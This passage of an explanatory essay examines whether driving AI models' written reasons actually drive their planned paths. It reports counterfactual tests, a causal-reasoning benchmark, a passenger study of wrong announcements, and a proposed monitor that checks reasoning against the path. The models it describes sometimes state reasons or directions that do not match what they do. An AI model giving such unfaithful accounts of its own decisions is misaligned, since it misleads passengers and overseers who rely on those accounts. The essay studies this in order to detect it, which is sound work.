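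In NVIDIA's model, the path can depend on the text but also directly on the images, just as a chatbot's answer can depend on a hint that its reasoning leaves out. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues measured how much the text contributes by altering what four models had written and having each compute a new path from the same images (*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, 2026). In one test they deleted the text. In another they had a language model rewrite the decision, so that "nudge left" because of a truck on the right became "nudge right" because of a truck on the left.

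Any change of wording might shift the path a little, so they subtracted the shift that a harmless paraphrase produced:

effect = D(altered text, original text) − D(paraphrase, original text),

where D is the average distance between the paths that the two texts lead to. For scale, they compared the result with what happened when they blanked the cameras, which moved the path by about 2.4 to 3.3 metres. They also checked whether the unaltered path ended on the side, left or right, that the text had given. Three of the models ran on the same recordings:

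| Model | Effect of deleting the text, as a share of blanking the cameras | Effect of rewriting the decision | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1, imitation training only | 7% | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | under 1% | 19% | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's text and path nearly always agreed about the direction, but deleting the text moved the path more than twice as far as rewriting the decision did, so the presence of text affected the path more than its content did. For Alpamayo-1.5, the content had more effect than the presence of text, but the stated direction predicted the path's side no better than chance. A model can therefore score well on agreement and poorly on dependence, or the reverse. For the fourth model, ORION, rewriting the decision had no more effect than a paraphrase.

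The coin-toss result may be partly due to the measure, which uses only the path's end point. If the text describes a nudge left round a truck, and the car makes that nudge and then returns to the middle of its lane, the measure may still count it as having gone right. Alpamayo-1.5's typical end points after "left" and after "right" were one centimetre apart, as we would expect if most of its nudges were brief. The Alpamayo-R1 that Manalu and colleagues tested had also never been trained with the reward for agreement.

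It isn't entirely a bad sign if altering the text has little effect on the car's path. If the images show a truck on the right and somebody changes the text to "nudge right", a safe model should ignore the text. The original reason may still have been accurate, provided the truck influenced both the text and the path. A narration can therefore be faithful either by helping to produce the manoeuvre or by correctly reporting what else produced it, which is what Kim and colleagues' sentences were supposed to do.

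Changing the picture tests the second possibility. Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had cited, filled in the background realistically, and had the model write and plan again. The new text consistently left out the erased object, which is encouraging, but the new path didn't always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 originally wrote that it would nudge right because of a stopped truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would nudge left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but its path stayed about the same.

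Erasing the red light to see whether the car still slows resembles the bank's test, which adds savings to an application and runs the program again. If the car slows just as much, "because the light is red" is probably inaccurate, unless the scene has two sufficient causes. With a red light and a stationary queue, for example, removing either one changes nothing.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on causes more directly. In one example, a car approaches a junction with a green light, a pedestrian beside the crossing and a parked vehicle. The car proceeds because of the light. The pedestrian would matter if she stepped out, and the parked vehicle doesn't matter. A narration could therefore mention the parked vehicle truthfully and still give the wrong reason. The best of 13 models answered 70.6 per cent of questions about such causal roles correctly, and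 four did worse than chance. Models that answered well didn't plan better paths, but with so few models the test could have detected only a strong relationship.

### When the narration names the wrong thing

These tests compare the text with the model, whereas a passenger compares it with what she sees on the street and may notice a mistake that doesn't affect the driving. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) studied how people react to such mistakes. Their 39 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and took three simulated rides of about four minutes each, in varying order, while the car announced what was ahead and why it was stopping or moving.

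On one ride the announcements were vague. They called a pedestrian a "road user", every car or bicycle a "vehicle", and a traffic light a "traffic sign". On the other two rides they were specific, but the researchers had inserted mistakes. On one, one of 22 announcements was wrong, calling a car a van. On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong. The car might announce a cyclist when a pedestrian was crossing, or say it was moving because the traffic light was off when the light was green. The car drove correctly throughout. After each ride, participants answered questions on seven-point scales.

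| Announcements | Felt safe | Felt anxious | Felt like taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.89 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Specific, 5% wrong | 4.93 | 2.79 | 3.31 |
| Specific, 50% wrong | 3.86 | 3.93 | 3.87 |

People were significantly more anxious on the ride where half the specific announcements were wrong than on either of the other rides. They also felt more like taking over than on the vague ride (p = 0.017), but not significantly more than on the ride with one mistake. They felt less safe than on the ride with one mistake. Their average perceived safety also differed from that on the vague ride, but not significantly.

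According to the paper's abstract, vague explanations lowered feelings of safety. The figures don't support this, since the scores for the vague ride and the ride with one mistake differ by only 0.04 points. Vague wording was more reassuring than specific wording only when the specific wording was often wrong.

One participant wrote that general terms made it feel as if the vehicle understood its surroundings better. That is a worrying reason to feel calm, because if a car misidentifies half of what is around it, the person supervising it should be uneasy and ready to take over. Vague announcements would keep that person from noticing the mistakes. A manufacturer that chose whichever wording kept passengers calmest would end up hiding the faults of its worst cars.

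But a vague word sometimes leaves out only details that don't matter. In the simulator, the car would have stopped for a pedestrian or a cyclist alike, so "a road user is crossing" omitted nothing that affected the stop. In Tempe, however, "Object ahead" would have hidden the changes of class that led to the crash. A developer can test whether the class matters by changing it in a recording and checking whether the car's path changes.

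"Traffic sign" is harder to defend, because the car must get the colour of the light right and a passenger can check it. One participant asked to hear whether the light was red or green. Omeiza and colleagues also didn't test an announcement that expresses uncertainty, such as "Something is crossing, and the system can't tell what it is." This would describe the fault specifically and truthfully, and it might alarm people less than hearing a pedestrian called a cyclist.

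### A few seconds to listen

Passengers want explanations only in some situations. Shen and colleagues (2020), in *To Explain or Not to Explain*, had people rate how necessary an explanation was in 1,103 video clips, and found that the ratings depended on the situation and on what kind of driver the person was. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) summarises several other studies. People preferred to hear an explanation just before the car acted rather than afterwards. They wanted explanations in risky situations and near-crashes rather than a continuous stream, which could overload a driver who still had duties.

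Those preferences are hard to satisfy together, because a near-crash leaves the least time to explain anything beforehand. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, "The car slows because the light is red" takes about 3.2 seconds to say, during which a car at 30 mph covers 43 metres. NVIDIA's model writes 40 tokens of reasons in only 70 milliseconds, but hearing those tokens, around 30 words, would take about 12 seconds, twice the duration of the path they are meant to explain. For sudden manoeuvres, the labels it was trained on are placed about half a second before the car reacts, which is enough time for one spoken word.

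A situation can also change faster than anyone can describe it, as the Tempe car's classification of Herzberg did. Leue and colleagues ask for the timing of explanations to be adjustable, but adjusting it doesn't create more time to explain.

In an emergency, a car should probably give a warning of a word or two and explain later. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) similarly distinguishes safety-critical information, which people need immediately, from explanations that can wait until after the trip. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) adds that people may also want an explanation of driving that is harmless but odd, such as a detour. In such cases, a passenger has time to listen and perhaps ask a further question.

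### The narrations under the four conditions

The verdicts below are for a passenger who wants to know why the car is doing something and what it will do next, assuming she hears the sentence in time.

| Sentence and circumstances | Communicative effectiveness | Accuracy sufficiency | Truth sufficiency | Epistemic satisfaction | Effective explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Slowing because the light is red", from a model that stops slowing if someone erases the light | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it | Meets it, probably | Yes, probably |
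| The same sentence, from a model that slows only for the car in front | Fails: she will expect it to move off on green | Fails | Meets it | Meets it, probably | No |
| "Nudging left to pass the truck", while the car moves right | Fails | Fails | Meets it about the truck | Fails, if she notices | No |
| "Stopping because a cyclist is crossing", about a pedestrian whom the system classifies as a cyclist | Meets it for this stop | Meets it | Meets it only if the difference can't affect her | Fails for many | Doubtful |
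| "Stopping because a road user is crossing", about the same pedestrian | Meets it for this stop | Meets it, if the class made no difference | Meets it | Meets it, probably | Yes, for this stop |

Kim and colleagues' sentences could belong in either of the first two rows, and we can't determine which from their ratings. NVIDIA's agreement score can't distinguish the two rows either, because in both the car slows as predicted in the text.

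The last two rows would be different for a safety driver who has to judge whether the system's perception is reliable. "Cyclist" is the more useful word for her because she can look up and see the mistake.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a monitor that compares a model's reasoning with its path while the car is driving, which could catch the mismatch in the third row. One obstacle is that the text describes the path relative to the scene ("pass the truck"), whereas the path itself is a list of coordinates, so the monitor first has to locate the truck. A car with such a monitor could withhold a sentence that contradicts its path.

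The monitor wouldn't catch the error in the second row, where the text fits the path but gives the wrong cause. To find that error, someone has to erase the light from the input and run the model again. A passenger can't do that as she approaches a junction, but the developer can run the test on thousands of recordings before selling her the car.
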